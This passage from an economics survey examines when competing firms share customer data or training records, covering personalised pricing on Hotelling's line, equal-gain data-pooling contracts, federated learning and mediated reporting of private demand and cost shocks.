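| No sharing | 22.2 | 96.0 | 140.4 |
| Full sharing | 20.0 | 104.0 | 144.0 |
| Harmless exchange, best for the shops | 23.1 | 96.9 | 143.1 |
| Harmless exchange, best for consumers | 22.2 | 99.6 | 144.0 |

In the third row, B reveals its exclusive customers between 1/6 and 1/3, and A does the same between 2/3 and 5/6. In the last row, B reveals everyone between 1/6 and 1/2, and A reveals everyone between 1/2 and 5/6. That last exchange leaves profits unchanged, so the shops would have no reason to choose it.

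The sellers also have little reason to choose the kind of exchange in the third row if they can find a more profitable one. In the market with two groups, they could instead reveal their customers from 1/8 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 7/8. Each would then earn 27.5 rather than 23, and consumers' gain would fall to 89. Exchange removes the need for a payment in harmful schemes as well as beneficial ones.

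### What the shop with the data would choose

In *Selling Data to a Competitor*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz return to the case in which only B has data. They find that joint profit is highest when B reveals every customer on A's half, from 0 to 1/2. A can then make personal offers to all the customers it can win, so it doesn't need its posted price to attract them. It can set that price at v − t/2 (128 in the example), which lets B charge customers on its own half the full value of the good to them, minus travel costs. B's profit doubles from 36 to 72, even if it gives the data away.

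This outcome is fragile because no customer pays A's posted price, so A has no reason to set it at 128 rather than lower. If A posted a price of zero, B would earn 16, less than it earned before sharing. The paper acknowledges that equilibria with lower prices exist, and suggests withholding data on a few of the customers nearest A so that A has a reason to care about its posted price. This is the earlier scheme from ε to 1/2, with ε close to zero.

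Choe, Cong and Wang (2022), in *Softening Competition through Unilateral Sharing of Customer Data*, find a free scheme that earns B more than that one. In the layout used here, B reveals customers between about 0.03 and 0.29. A can then post a price of about 60 and sell at that price only to the 3% of customers nearest to it, or post a much lower price and try to win customers beyond 0.29. B reveals just enough customers to make the high price at least as profitable, so A posts it. B then keeps most of the customers in the second quarter and charges them higher prices than before.

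A rule could also let any customer buy at A's posted price, even after A has made them a personal offer. Choe and colleagues find that this rule makes consumers worse off, even though it looks like consumer protection. A can no longer post a low price to poach distant customers without undercutting its own personal offers. B can therefore share data on fewer customers, only the 15% or so nearest A, and still rely on A to keep its posted price high.

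| Customers B reveals to A, free of charge | A's profit | B's profit | Consumers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 36 | 96 | 140 |
| 0 to 1/2, if A posts 128 | 16 | 72 | 56 | 144 |
| 0.03 to 0.29 | 13 | 56 | 72 | 141 |
| 0 to 0.15, if customers may always use A's posted price | 8 | 63 | 65 | 136 |

The last row assumes that A posts 64, the lowest price that fits the scheme.

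Choe and colleagues prove that the data-rich shop's best scheme lowers consumers' gain even when consumers aren't evenly spread, as long as their distribution meets a standard condition. Total surplus rises if B gives up some customers to A, because those customers are closer to A. Otherwise it falls.

Consumers should welcome even a scheme like this when a new competitor wouldn't enter without it. Suppose A hasn't opened yet and opening would cost it 10. Without sharing, A would earn 8, so it would stay out. B, alone on the line and knowing everyone's location, would charge each customer the full value of the good less travel costs, leaving consumers with nothing. If A expects B to share data once it opens, it expects to earn 13, so it enters. B does then share, because it earns 56 by sharing and 36 otherwise, and consumers gain 72. Choe and colleagues make the general point that the prospect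 of sharing makes entry more likely.

Consumers might also protect themselves if B needed their consent to share their data. *Selling Data to a Competitor* shows that this can lead the shops to the harmless sale, which covers data on customers between 1/4 and 3/8. Customers nearer to A refuse, because A would charge them more if it could identify them. Those from 1/4 onwards agree, because A's personal offer is better than what they pay now. Since B can't sell data on the quarter of customers nearest to A, the harmless sale is also the most profitable one available.

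But this relies on a whole group of customers refusing together. If everyone else on A's half has agreed and A has posted 128, a single customer who refuses only faces a very high price instead of a moderate personal one. Each customer then agrees because the others have, and the shops carry out the sale that leaves customers on B's half with nothing. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz argue that customers would settle on the better outcome because it is the best one that harms none of them. That seems optimistic, because thousands of strangers clicking on consent forms can't coordinate and probably don't know where on the line they are.

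### Agreeing to share before there is any data

So far we have taken B's data as given. In practice, sellers often learn about customers by selling to them, and an agreement to pool data can change how hard they compete for those first sales.

*Behavior-Based Personalized Pricing* (Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay, 2022) models this kind of pricing with two shops over two periods. In the first period, neither shop knows anything about individual customers, and each posts one price. Each shop then learns the location of everyone who bought from it. In the second period, it makes those customers personal offers and posts a price for its rival's customers. Before the first period, the shops can commit to pooling whatever they learn. Travel costs rise with the square of distance, but this doesn't affect prices or profits.

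With t at 64, the results for the two shops are:

| | First-period prices | First-period profits | Second-period profits | Total profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 13.7 and 4.6 | 4.9 and 2.9 | 15.3 and 20.9 | 20.2 and 23.8 |
| Full pooling | 64 and 64 | 32 and 32 | 16 and 16 | 48 and 48 |

Without pooling, each first-period sale gives a shop customer data that its rival won't have, so both shops charge almost nothing to win the sale. If they have agreed to pool, both get the data whoever makes the sale, so they have no reason to cut prices for it, and first-period prices return to the level of a market without data. Pooling makes the second period more competitive, but the shops lose much less there than they gain in the first.

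Each shop would therefore accept full pooling here without any payment or selection, though it was the only scheme that two shops with existing data could never agree on. Consumers lose about 50 over the two periods. Fewer customers buy from the more distant shop, so total surplus rises, but by less than 2.

The result depends on when the shops decide whether to pool. If they decide at the end of the first period, they have already charged the low prices, and pooling would cut their joint second-period profit from 36.2 to 32, so they refuse. The result also depends on nearly everyone buying in the first period. When v is below t, some customers buy nothing in that period, and Choe and colleagues find that the shops no longer gain from pooling.

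In other models, too, sellers agree to share at their customers' expense. De Nijs (2017), in *Behavior-based price discrimination and customer information sharing*, lets rivals share their customers' identities between two periods of competition. In equilibrium, one firm passes its data to the other, and the added profit comes from customers. Jentzsch, Sapi and Suleymanova studied sellers with data on where customers are and on how much they mind travelling. According to Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, they found that sharing both kinds of data hurts the sellers, while sharing only the second kind can help them and typically harms consumers.

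### When consumers lose from full pooling too

In the first example, the sellers refused full pooling and consumers would have gained from it. This depends on where the customers are and on whether all of them buy.

Suppose a tenth of customers live at A's location and the rest live at 0.4, slightly closer to A than to B. Without data, A's most profitable single price is 12.8, at which it sells to everyone and B earns nothing. If B gives A its data, A can charge the nearest tenth 64 and the others 12.8. A's profit rises from 12.8 to 17.9, and the nearest customers pay the whole increase. B loses nothing by sharing, so it would sell the data for any positive price.

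Or suppose customers are evenly spread again but value the good at only 20, with t still at 64. Nobody will travel more than about a third of the line, so the two shops have no customers in common. Without B's data, A sets a single price of 10, earns about 1.6, and leaves its customers with a total gain of about 0.8. With it, A would charge each customer exactly what they are willing to pay, doubling its profit and leaving them no gain. B is again unaffected and glad to sell the data. Total surplus rises here because A can now serve people who wouldn't pay 10.

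Rhodes and Zhou show that the second example reflects a wider pattern. For any number of firms, they compare what happens when every firm personalises its prices with what happens when each charges all its customers the same price. If everyone would buy at these uniform prices, personalised pricing lowers profits and benefits consumers overall, under a standard condition on how tastes are distributed. But it can raise profits and harm consumers if enough people would buy nothing at uniform prices, because production is costly or they have good alternatives. Rhodes and Zhou consider it more realistic that some people buy nothing, which weakens any general claim that consumers want sellers to pool information.

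They also find that consumers can be worse off when only some firms have data than when all or none do. This doesn't happen on the evenly spread line with v at 160, where consumers gain 80 when neither shop has data, 96 when only B has it and 112 when both do. In markets where it does happen, forcing B to share its data or stopping it from personalising prices could help consumers.

Rivals' predictions can also become alike without any exchange of data, for example if they train their pricing algorithms on similar data or start from the same pre-trained model. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) finds that consumers do worse as the firms' predictions become more closely correlated. When customers are very sensitive to price, firms may accept less accurate predictions to coordinate. On Hotelling's line, by contrast, shared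 knowledge made the shops compete harder. Any customer location a shop learns there is exact, whereas the firms in Jo and colleagues' model have only predictions.

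## Companies that share training data for predictive models

The shops on Hotelling's line shared facts about customers they were about to serve. Companies can also share records of past customers, which each company then uses to train a model to predict what new customers will want. Sharing these records can change which company wins the new customers, even if prices stay the same.

As we saw earlier, profit in the model by Colin-Mourre and colleagues is market share times precision. A firm with N_i records has precision P(N_i), the chance that a visitor accepts its offer, and its share of visitors is

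P(N_i)^r / (ΣP(N_j)^r + P_0).

The number r measures how strongly customers react to differences in precision. P_0 is the pull on customers from firms outside the scheme, such as the fully informed giant the two retailers faced. All records come from the same population of customers, so firms differ only in how many they hold.

### What the larger firm will accept

In this example, one firm has 300 records and the other has 100, and a firm with n records has precision n/(n + 100). Customers choose only between these two firms (P_0 = 0), in proportion to precision (r = 1).

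Without sharing, the larger firm has a precision of 0.75 and the smaller one 0.50, so they attract 60% and 40% of customers. Their profits are 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20. Full pooling gives both firms 400 records, a precision of 0.80 and half the market, so each earns 0.40. The larger firm refuses because its own profit would fall, although joint profit would rise from 0.65 to 0.80.

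| Scheme | Larger firm's records | Smaller firm's records | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 300 | 100 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.650 |
| Full pooling | 400 | 400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Full pooling, smaller firm pays 0.10 | 400 | 400 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| Best joint profit both accept without payment | 400 | 165 | 0.450 | 0.272 | 0.722 |
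| Equal-gain contract | 400 | 114 | 0.480 | 0.213 | 0.693 |
| Best for the larger firm | 400 | 105 | 0.488 | 0.200 | 0.688 |

The larger firm loses 0.05 from full pooling and the smaller firm gains 0.20, so both benefit from pooling if the smaller firm pays the larger one an amount between those two figures. Full pooling always maximises joint profit in this model, so some set of payments can always get every firm to agree to it, provided that a refusal by any firm means nobody shares.

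Colin-Mourre and colleagues look for contracts that involve no payments. Such a contract must leave the larger firm with a profit of at least 0.45, which limits how much the smaller firm can learn. The best one gives the larger firm all the data and the smaller firm 65 of the larger firm's 300 records. Joint profit is then 0.722, which is 0.078 less than if the larger firm could be paid for its consent.

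The two retailers lost nothing when their mediator withheld information, because a customer who got a wrong offer from one could still buy from the other. Here each customer visits only one firm and buys nothing if they reject its offer. Joint profit therefore equals the share of customers who find something they want, and withholding data from either firm leaves some customers without a good match.

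The smaller firm is in a weak position. It would share all its records for as few as five in return, because it needs compensation for little besides the customers it would lose to a more precise rival. Any contract that gives it between five and 165 records leaves both firms at least as well off as before, and they have to agree on one.

### Equal gains

Colin-Mourre and colleagues suggest that firms would want similar percentage gains, because a firm that contributed a lot might object if its rivals doubled their sales while its own rose by 10%. Their *equal-gain contract* raises every firm's precision by the same percentage, which leaves the firms' relative market shares unchanged. In the example, the larger firm's precision rises by a fifteenth, from 0.75 to 0.80. The smaller firm's must also rise by a fifteenth, from 0.50 to 0.533, which takes only 14 more records. The firms still have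 60% and 40% of the market, and each earns a fifteenth more.

This condition reduces joint profit by a further 0.029. It also defines equality in a way that favors the larger firm, because equal percentages give that firm 0.030 and the smaller firm 0.013.

There is a whole family of such contracts, one for each value of a number γ between 0 and 1. The firm with the most data, here called firm 1, receives a fraction γ of everyone else's. Firm i then ends up with as many records as it needs for a precision of

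P(n_i) × P(n_1 + γ × the others' records) / P(n_1),

where n_i is the number of records it started with. At γ = 0 nobody shares, and every firm's profit rises with γ. The contract in the table has γ = 1.

The formula does not include r or P_0, so firms can agree on how much data each firm should receive even if they disagree about how customers choose. They do have to agree on the precision function.

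By Theorem 2, the contract with γ = 1 is the only one in the family that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other contract would make some firm better off without making another worse off. This is because a contract in this model is Pareto-optimal exactly when at least one firm receives all the data.

If no firm has all the data, the firms can share enough to raise everyone's precision by the same percentage, until the best-informed firm has all of it. Relative market shares stay the same, so every firm gains. After that, any change that helped some firms would have to give them more data, and the firm that already has all the data would lose customers to them because it can't receive more.

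A Pareto-optimal contract may still be unacceptable to one of the firms. Full pooling is Pareto-optimal, and so is a contract that gives the smaller firm everything and the larger firm nothing, which would cut the larger firm's profit from 0.45 to 0.363. But every market of this kind has an equal-gain contract, so some exchange always benefits every firm without payment. The identical producers and the sellers with personalised prices had no such guarantee.

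### Why hiding data does not pay

Each participating firm declares a number of records and sends copies of them to a central pool, which gives each firm the amount of data set in the contract. A firm might declare fewer records than it has, because it keeps its own records whatever it declares. It can't declare more, because it must hand over every record it declares. That safeguard is missing when nobody can check a firm's report.

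Full pooling would fail because each firm earns more by hiding all its records, whatever the other does, so neither would contribute any. If the larger firm claimed to have no records, it would still receive the smaller firm's 100 and would earn 0.492 instead of 0.40. The smaller firm would earn 0.413 by doing the same.

Under the equal-gain contract, hiding data backfires for both firms:

| Who under-declares | Records the smaller firm receives | Liar's profit | Profit if honest |
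|---|---|---|---|
| Larger firm declares 200 of its 300 | 29 instead of 14 | 0.470 | 0.480 |
| Smaller firm declares 50 of its 100 | 3 instead of 14 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

The larger firm receives all of its smaller rival's data whether or not it lies, so lying gains it nothing directly. But a firm with 200 records appears to benefit more from another 100 than a firm with 300 does. The contract has to match that apparent improvement, so it gives the smaller rival more.

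The smaller firm's lie hurts its rival, which ends up with 350 records instead of 400. But under the contract, the smaller firm now counts as one with a precision of 0.333 and receives only the three records such a firm would need to keep pace. It loses more from this than it gains from having a weaker rival.

By Theorem 5, a firm never gains by under-declaring its data under this contract if precision is *concave*, meaning that each extra record improves it by less than the one before. A fixed number of new records then improves a small data set by a larger percentage than a big one, so a larger firm does not benefit from pretending to be small. Since the equal-gain contract already removes the incentive for this lie, ensuring honesty causes no loss beyond the 0.693.

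Under the theorem, firms can receive fractions of a record, and rounding to whole records can leave a small incentive to lie. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain from lying, which is below 0.06% of profit if precision is n/(n + 1) and the smallest firm has 100 records. The limit is much higher for models that learn more slowly. With the n/(n + 100) used here, the same formula gives possible gains of up to 3%, though the true figure may be far lower.

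### A test with hotel bookings

Colin-Mourre and colleagues measured precision on real data from Expedia, a website where people search for and book hotels. They drew 500,000 observations from a public set of more than 38 million and kept the roughly 41,000 in which the customer made a booking. Expedia had sorted its hotels into 100 groups by features such as price and star rating. The researchers trained random forests, a standard type of prediction model, to predict which group a customer would book from.

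They set three prediction tasks. From hardest to easiest, these required the right group to be the model's top guess, among its top three or among its top five. For each task, they measured accuracy at 20 training-set sizes between 100 and 20,000 records, averaging over 20 models at each size, and used the resulting curve as P.

They then simulated markets of two to ten firms that held 20,000 records in total. Depending on the simulation, each firm had 90%, 75% or 60% as many records as the next larger one. Under the equal-gain contract, profits rose by between 8% and 68%. The gain was smallest with two firms of very unequal size and the easiest task, and largest with many firms of similar size and the hardest task.

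The simulations include no outside firms, so market shares stay fixed and every firm's profit rises by the same percentage as the largest firm's precision. This explains the whole range of gains, because pooling improves the largest firm's precision less when that firm already has more of the records. The largest firm starts with 12,500 of the 20,000 records in the market with the 8% gain, and with about 3,100 in the market of ten similar firms.

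Gains also rose with the number of firms, probably because the total number of records was fixed, so adding firms left the largest one with fewer. Colin-Mourre and colleagues instead attribute the rise to firms becoming more alike, but in their most unequal ten-firm market, the smallest firm has about 1% as many records as the largest.

The measured curves weren't perfectly concave, so the proof that firms can't profit by lying didn't strictly apply. The researchers therefore searched for profitable lies by trying every amount a firm could hide. When one firm under-declared and the rest were honest, it could gain at most 0.038% of its profit. When two firms under-declared at once, neither could gain more than 1.42%.

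Both maximums come from the easiest task in the most unequal market of ten firms. The smallest firm there has about 80 records, but the measurements began at 100, so the researchers filled in that end of the curve by assuming that a model without data is never right. The true incentives may differ for very small firms, but elsewhere the gains were mostly close to zero.

The accuracy figures are real, but the study only simulated customers switching to websites with better recommendations, so the gains depend on the assumed formula for market shares. The contract would also be expensive to use, since the firms would have to train many models at different data sizes to learn the precision function.

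### When a group can do better apart

The equal-gain contract compares each firm's profit with what it would earn if nobody shared. But with three or more firms, some of them might prefer to share only among themselves.

Suppose three firms have 100 records each and precision is again n/(n + 100). The equal-gain contract then amounts to full pooling, and each firm earns 0.250. If two of them left and pooled without the third, each would win a larger share of customers but have a less precise model. Each would then earn only 0.242, so they stay. But if customers are more sensitive to precision, with r = 2, the two would earn 0.260 each and would leave.

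Tang and colleagues study this problem for firms that care only about market share. Leaving is more attractive to these firms because a better model has no value to them unless their rivals' models are worse. Each firm can share any fraction of its data. An exchange is stable if no group of firms could make all its members better off by leaving, again assuming the worst case, in which all the firms left behind share everything.

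A stable exchange is easiest to find when competition is fiercest. If all customers go to the most accurate firm, a stable exchange always exists (Theorem 1). For example, two of three identical firms can exchange everything and split the market, leaving the third with no customers. The third can't lure either partner away, because a deal that made them equally accurate would still give the partner only half the market, and a deal that left the third firm less accurate would bring the third firm no customers.

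If market shares respond smoothly to accuracy instead, the third firm can offer one of the other two all its data in exchange for a tiny amount of that firm's data. Its new partner would then have almost the whole market, and the third firm would have some customers instead of none. The firm that lost its partner could then make a similar offer. Full exchange isn't stable either, because any two of the three firms can raise their market shares from a third to a half each by leaving together.

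Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that no stable exchange exists in a simple version of this market with three or more firms. Even when the number of firms is very large and shares are proportional to accuracy, some group can always raise its members' shares by about 21%. This version exaggerates the instability because it assumes that a firm's own data are useless without other firms' data.

Stability returns if every group splits its revenue equally among its members (Theorem 3). A firm with a large market share then has no reason to leave for a lopsided deal with a weaker firm, because it would have to give up half of their combined revenue. But competition authorities might well object to rivals sharing revenue.

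### When data lower costs

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, consider firms that use data to produce more cheaply. A taxi company, for example, can use records of past trips to schedule its drivers better. Its expected cost per unit with n records is

a + b/n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfect model. The exponent β measures how easy the task is to learn. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable part of the cost. If β is 1/2, the firm needs four times as much data to do that. The same equations also describe data that make a product more useful to its buyers.

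The firms compete on quantity or price, as the producers with demand forecasts did, and μ again measures how similar their products are, up to 1 for identical ones. With quantity competition, firm i gains from full pooling with firm j if

(2 − μ)(fall in i's cost) > μ(i's cost advantage over j before pooling).

The smaller firm has no cost advantage to lose, so it always wants to pool. The larger firm agrees only if its rival has enough data. The table gives the smallest fraction of the combined data that the rival must hold for the easier task (β = 1) and the harder one (β = 1/2).

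| Similarity of products (μ) | Quantity competition, easier task | Quantity competition, harder task | Price competition, easier task | Price competition, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 31% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 39% | 47% | 46% |

A rival with 100 of the 400 records would be an acceptable partner only if the two firms' products were quite different. In the market-share model, the smaller firm would need about 35% of the 400 records to be an acceptable partner.

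By Theorem 5.2 of the paper, these limits always rise as the products become more similar and fall as the task gets harder. On a hard task, even a firm with a lot of data can still learn much from more. But the table suggests that difficulty affects the decision to pool everything much less than product similarity does.

The difficulty of the task matters more if firms can share part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the two firms choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, a standard model of bargaining, and that data have only a small effect on costs. Under these assumptions, the smaller firm always shares everything. If the firms hold 300 and 100 records and μ = 0.5, the larger firm returns about 22 records when the task is easier and 43 when it is harder. As with the equal-gain contract, the firms can agree without payment, but the exchange is very uneven.

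In one variation, consumers spend a fixed sum on two identical products, whatever the price, and the larger firm always refuses full pooling. If that sum is 1 and the firms' unit costs are 0.5 and 1, the larger firm earns 0.444 and the smaller earns 0.111. Once pooling makes their costs equal, each earns 0.25, however low those costs are, because consumers spend no more than before. Joint profit falls from 0.556 to 0.50, so no side payment could make both firms better off.

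In the main model, two firms with equal amounts of data always pool their data, since neither has an advantage to lose. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, show that even identical firms may refuse. The firms in their model use machines, such as warehouse robots, that produce data as they work. Pooling these data makes both firms' machines more productive and raises total output.

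If the fleets are a fixed size and cost nothing to run, both firms gain from pooling only when the industry's revenue rises, because each earns half of it. If pooling increases output by 20% and the price drops by 10%, revenue rises by 8% and the firms pool. If the price drops by 25% instead, revenue falls by 10% and they refuse. Once they had pooled, each would still run all its robots, because its rival would bear half the loss from the lower price.

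Whether firms pool their data depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. Firms pool if it is above 1 over the relevant range of output and refuse if it is below 1. Tong and Manea conclude that compulsory sharing is least likely to be beneficial for necessities, whose buyers respond little to price. However, their calculation covers only the firms' revenue and omits what consumers gain when the price of a necessity falls.

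In the same paper, firms also choose how many robots to buy, which determines how much data they create. When the price is fixed, pooling raises profits, but each firm buys too few robots at first because it ignores how much its data will help the other firm.

Tsoy and Konstantinov consider markets with more than two firms. In one version, any firm can join an agreement whose members share data only with one another. A firm always wants to join a pool that holds more data than it does, so every firm up to some size joins and the larger ones stay out. In another version, firms take turns proposing groups, starting with the largest. Across 10,000 simulated markets for each setting, the average group was smaller when products were more similar or the task was easier.

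### Federated learning between rivals

*Federated learning* lets companies train a joint model without exchanging raw data. Each company trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central server. The server combines them and returns an improved model to everyone. This helps protect customers' privacy, but it gives a rival a better model, so the larger firm has the same reason to refuse.

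Competing firms that agree to train a joint model may have no reason to hold back data. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two firms that first decide whether to train a joint model, then how much data to contribute, and finally what prices to charge. More data in the joint model improve both firms' products by the same amount. Once the firms have joined, each contributes all its data, because holding any back would make its own product worse as well as its rival's.

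This result depends on a firm having no use for the data it holds back. If the firm could train the joint model further on its remaining records, its product would be just as good whatever it contributed, and contributing would only help its rival. It would then contribute nothing, like the firms that hid their data from full pooling. Companies can often adapt a shared model to their own data, so the worry about free-riding seems more justified than the paper suggests.

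If both firms do contribute everything, the only question is whether they join. The smaller firm always wants to. The larger one, firm 1, agrees if

[f(D_1 + D_2) − f(D_2)] / [f(D_1 + D_2) − f(D_1)] < (2 − μ²)/μ,

where D_1 and D_2 are the firms' records and f is the improvement in quality that a given amount of data brings. The left side compares the smaller firm's improvement with the larger firm's. The right side falls as the products become more similar, so the larger firm tolerates less of a difference. The quality of the products before training doesn't matter.

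If f is the square root of the number of records, a firm with 300 records pools data with a rival that has 100 only if μ is below about 0.48. If the rival has 200, the limit rises to 0.82.

The smaller firm can also pay the larger one to join, but Meng and colleagues show that this works only at intermediate levels of competition. With the paper's example values of 300 and 100 records and starting qualities of 20 and 15, a payment works for μ between 0.48 and about 0.79. Below that range no payment is necessary, and above it the larger firm loses more than the smaller one gains. In the market-share model, where prices never change, a payment could always get the firms to pool all their data. In Meng and colleagues' model the firms set prices, and making two similar products equally good leaves both firms less able to charge for quality.

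Consumers gain whenever both firms agree to train a joint model without a payment. Prices rise, but buyers value the improvement in the products more than the extra they pay.

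## Firms that already know their own information when asked to share

The firms in the last section could hide records but could not invent them. A firm that reports its own costs or demand can make up the figures, and when asked, it usually already knows whether the truth helps or hurts it. Most of the models so far avoid this problem by having firms commit ex ante, before they learn anything. Natarajan, Kostamis and Mersereau argue that firms more often decide after they have learned their information, because antitrust worries make them reluctant to sign blanket agreements and agreements between competitors to exchange information are not binding.

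The main example here comes from Dai and Merotto, whose firms set prices for differentiated goods. With two firms, firm i sells

D + d_i − p_i/2 + r p_j

units at price p_i, and each unit costs it C + c_i. Both firms know D and C. The private information is either a shock to the firm's own demand, d_i, or a shock to its own cost, c_i.

We begin with demand shocks, so c_i is zero. We set r = 0.25, C = 4 and D = 1.5. Each firm's shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, independently of the other's. A firm's best price is then 3.5 + d_i, plus a quarter of the price it expects its rival to charge, and its expected profit is half the square of its markup over cost.

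| Firm's demand shock | Profit with no sharing | Profit with full pooling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| −0.25 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.681 | 0.723 |
| Average | 0.264 | 0.273 |

Full pooling raises average profit by about 3%, so two firms that decide before learning their demand shocks both agree to it. But a rival that learns a firm's demand is weak expects that firm to set a low price and cuts its own price. Any firm with a shock below about −0.08 therefore loses from pooling. If the firms already know their shocks when they decide, and rivals infer nothing from a refusal, each firm refuses 42% of the time.

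### Reports that nobody can check

If the two firms tell each other their shocks and each believes the other, a firm that overstates its shock by 0.1 raises its rival's price by about 0.027. The firm loses nothing by lying, because it learns its rival's shock whatever it reports. Both firms would therefore claim the strongest possible demand, so neither would believe the other.

Dai and Merotto ask whether a mediator can do better. Their mediator starts with no information of its own, collects a private report from each firm, and sends back a private price recommendation, which the firm may ignore. The scheme must give firms reason both to report honestly and to follow the recommendations. Dai and Merotto call communication informative if the outcome differs from the one without communication.

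A firm's report can affect its profit by changing the price it expects its rival to charge and by changing how much it learns about that price before setting its own. The first effect matters more to firms with large markups, because they earn more from each customer that a higher rival price sends them. The second effect is worth the same to every firm in this model, whatever its true shock. A mediator can therefore use information to compensate a firm, by telling it more when its report leads the rival to charge less.

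Corollary 1 of the paper says when this is enough. With n firms, a mean shock of μ and a lowest possible shock of θ_L, informative communication about private demand is possible if and only if

μ − θ_L > [2D + (2r(n − 1) − 1)C + 2μ] / (3 − 2r(n − 1)).

The corollary also assumes that demand is high enough that no firm wants to price below cost, which holds in the example. There, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is (2D − 2)/2.5. Communication is possible at D = 1.5, where the right side is 0.4, but no mediator can achieve anything at D = 2, where it is 0.8. The result changes at D = 1.625. Stronger demand gives every firm a larger markup, and so a stronger reason to push up its rival's price, but it doesn't make information more valuable.

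Prices alone don't show whether communication is possible in a market. If D rises to 2 while C falls to 3, the firms charge the same prices as at D = 1.5 and C = 4, and full pooling would add the same amount to their profits. But communication would now require the lowest shock to lie more than 1 below the mean, so it is impossible.

### How a cutoff gets weak firms to tell the truth

Dai and Merotto construct a scheme with a cutoff to prove that communication is possible. In the example with D = 1.5, the mediator can ask each firm only whether its shock is below −0.38, which is true of 12% of firms. If both say yes, the mediator tells them so. Otherwise it sends both a standard message.

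A firm that agrees to share learns whether its rival is weak too, while a firm that refuses always gets the standard message and learns nothing. The rival charges 4.08 on average if it is weak and 4.73 if it isn't. Knowing this is worth about 0.0014 to any firm, but agreeing also makes the rival charge 0.019 less on average, because weak rivals cut their prices when they learn that both firms are weak.

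| Firm's demand shock | Markup with no sharing | Cost of saying "weak" | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| −0.38 | 0.29 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 |

Firms therefore answer truthfully, with those below the cutoff saying yes and those above it saying no. At D = 2, even the weakest firm has a markup of 0.83, and the information is no longer worth what the firm would lose. In the general version, the mediator sometimes sends the standard message even when all firms are weak, which helps Dai and Merotto prove that a workable cutoff exists whenever the condition holds.

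Full pooling lowers the weakest firm's profit by 15%, whereas the cutoff scheme raises it by 5%. Dai and Merotto prove that, in their model, no firm loses from an incentive-compatible scheme (one in which firms do best by reporting honestly), whatever its shock. They also prove that if communication is possible at all, some scheme makes every firm strictly better off. The first result holds because a firm could always ignore its shock and pick a report at random, in the same proportions in which the shocks occur. It would then expect the same average price from its rival as without sharing, and it might learn something useful, so it would do at least as well as without sharing. Honest reporting must be at least as profitable as this random report, because otherwise the firm would misreport.

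So in this market a firm that already knows its shock would join any scheme that gets honest reports, but getting those reports is difficult. By contrast, the two retailers who each knew part of a customer's taste needed no extra incentive to obey the scheme, which was limited instead by the need to get them to join.

Proposition 4 compares how voluntary participation and reliance on firms' own reports affect the highest achievable joint profit. If firms decide before seeing their data whether to give a mediator direct access to it, making participation voluntary does not lower that profit. The firms are alike, so each firm's share is at least what it would earn without sharing, and the mediator can threaten to share nothing if any firm refuses. But if the mediator has to rely on reports from firms that already know their own information, the highest achievable joint profit is strictly lower,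 unless sharing nothing is already optimal.

The loss can be large. In the example, full pooling adds 0.0087 to a firm's average profit, while the cutoff scheme adds only 0.0004, although another truthful scheme might do somewhat better. Under full pooling, every firm learns the same amount whatever it reports, so the mediator has nothing extra to offer a firm that admits to weak demand.

Money could replace information as the incentive for firms to report honestly. Dai and Merotto describe a related model by Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2026), in which firms pay a designer for recommendations at prices that depend on what they report. With those payments, requiring honest reports does not reduce the firms' best joint outcome.

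The firms cannot replace the mediator here by talking directly. If both announce their shocks publicly at the same moment, a firm's own announcement does not affect what it hears from its rival, so it learns nothing extra by honestly admitting weakness. Dai and Merotto prove that public announcements about private demand are always uninformative when prices stay above cost. Ziv (1993) had noticed the same problem for firms that choose quantities and know only their own costs. For two such firms, Goltsman and Pavlov (2014) gave a condition under which a mediator with a similar cutoff can succeed.

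Leaving some firms out also makes honesty harder to sustain, because those taking part have as much reason to lie as before but the mediator has less to tell them. Suppose there are three firms, with r = 0.2, C = 4 and D = 1, and the lowest shock is 0.6 below the mean. Communication requires the lowest shock to be at least about 0.55 below the mean if all three firms take part and about 0.62 below if only two do, so here it is possible only with all three.

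### Private costs

When the private information is about costs, no mediator can achieve anything, however widely costs vary. A rival that learns a firm's cost is high will charge more, because it expects the firm's price to be high. But a high-cost firm gains less from a rival's higher price than a low-cost firm does. A firm whose unit cost is 1 higher raises its price by only 0.5, so its markup is smaller.

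Low-cost firms thus have the most to gain from claiming high costs. A mediator might try to keep them honest by giving better information to firms that report low costs. But that information is worth just as much to high-cost firms, and they care less about what the rival charges. Any offer good enough to keep low-cost firms honest would therefore lead high-cost firms to report low costs. Both kinds of firm will report truthfully only if the rival's expected price is the same after every report, and then the reports have no effect. Payments tied to reports fail too, because a dollar is worth the same to both kinds of firm.

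Firms often have information that bears on both demand and cost. A firm might know that its product has turned out unusually well made, which attracts buyers but also costs more to produce. Let one extra unit of quality raise demand by w and unit cost by 1 − w. For two firms with r = 0.25, the outcome depends on w as follows:

| Demand weight w | Can sharing raise joint profit? | Can a mediator get informative reports? |
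|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.09 | No | No |
| About 0.09 to 0.33 | Yes | No |
| Above about 0.33 | Yes | Yes, if the relevant extreme of quality is far enough from the mean |

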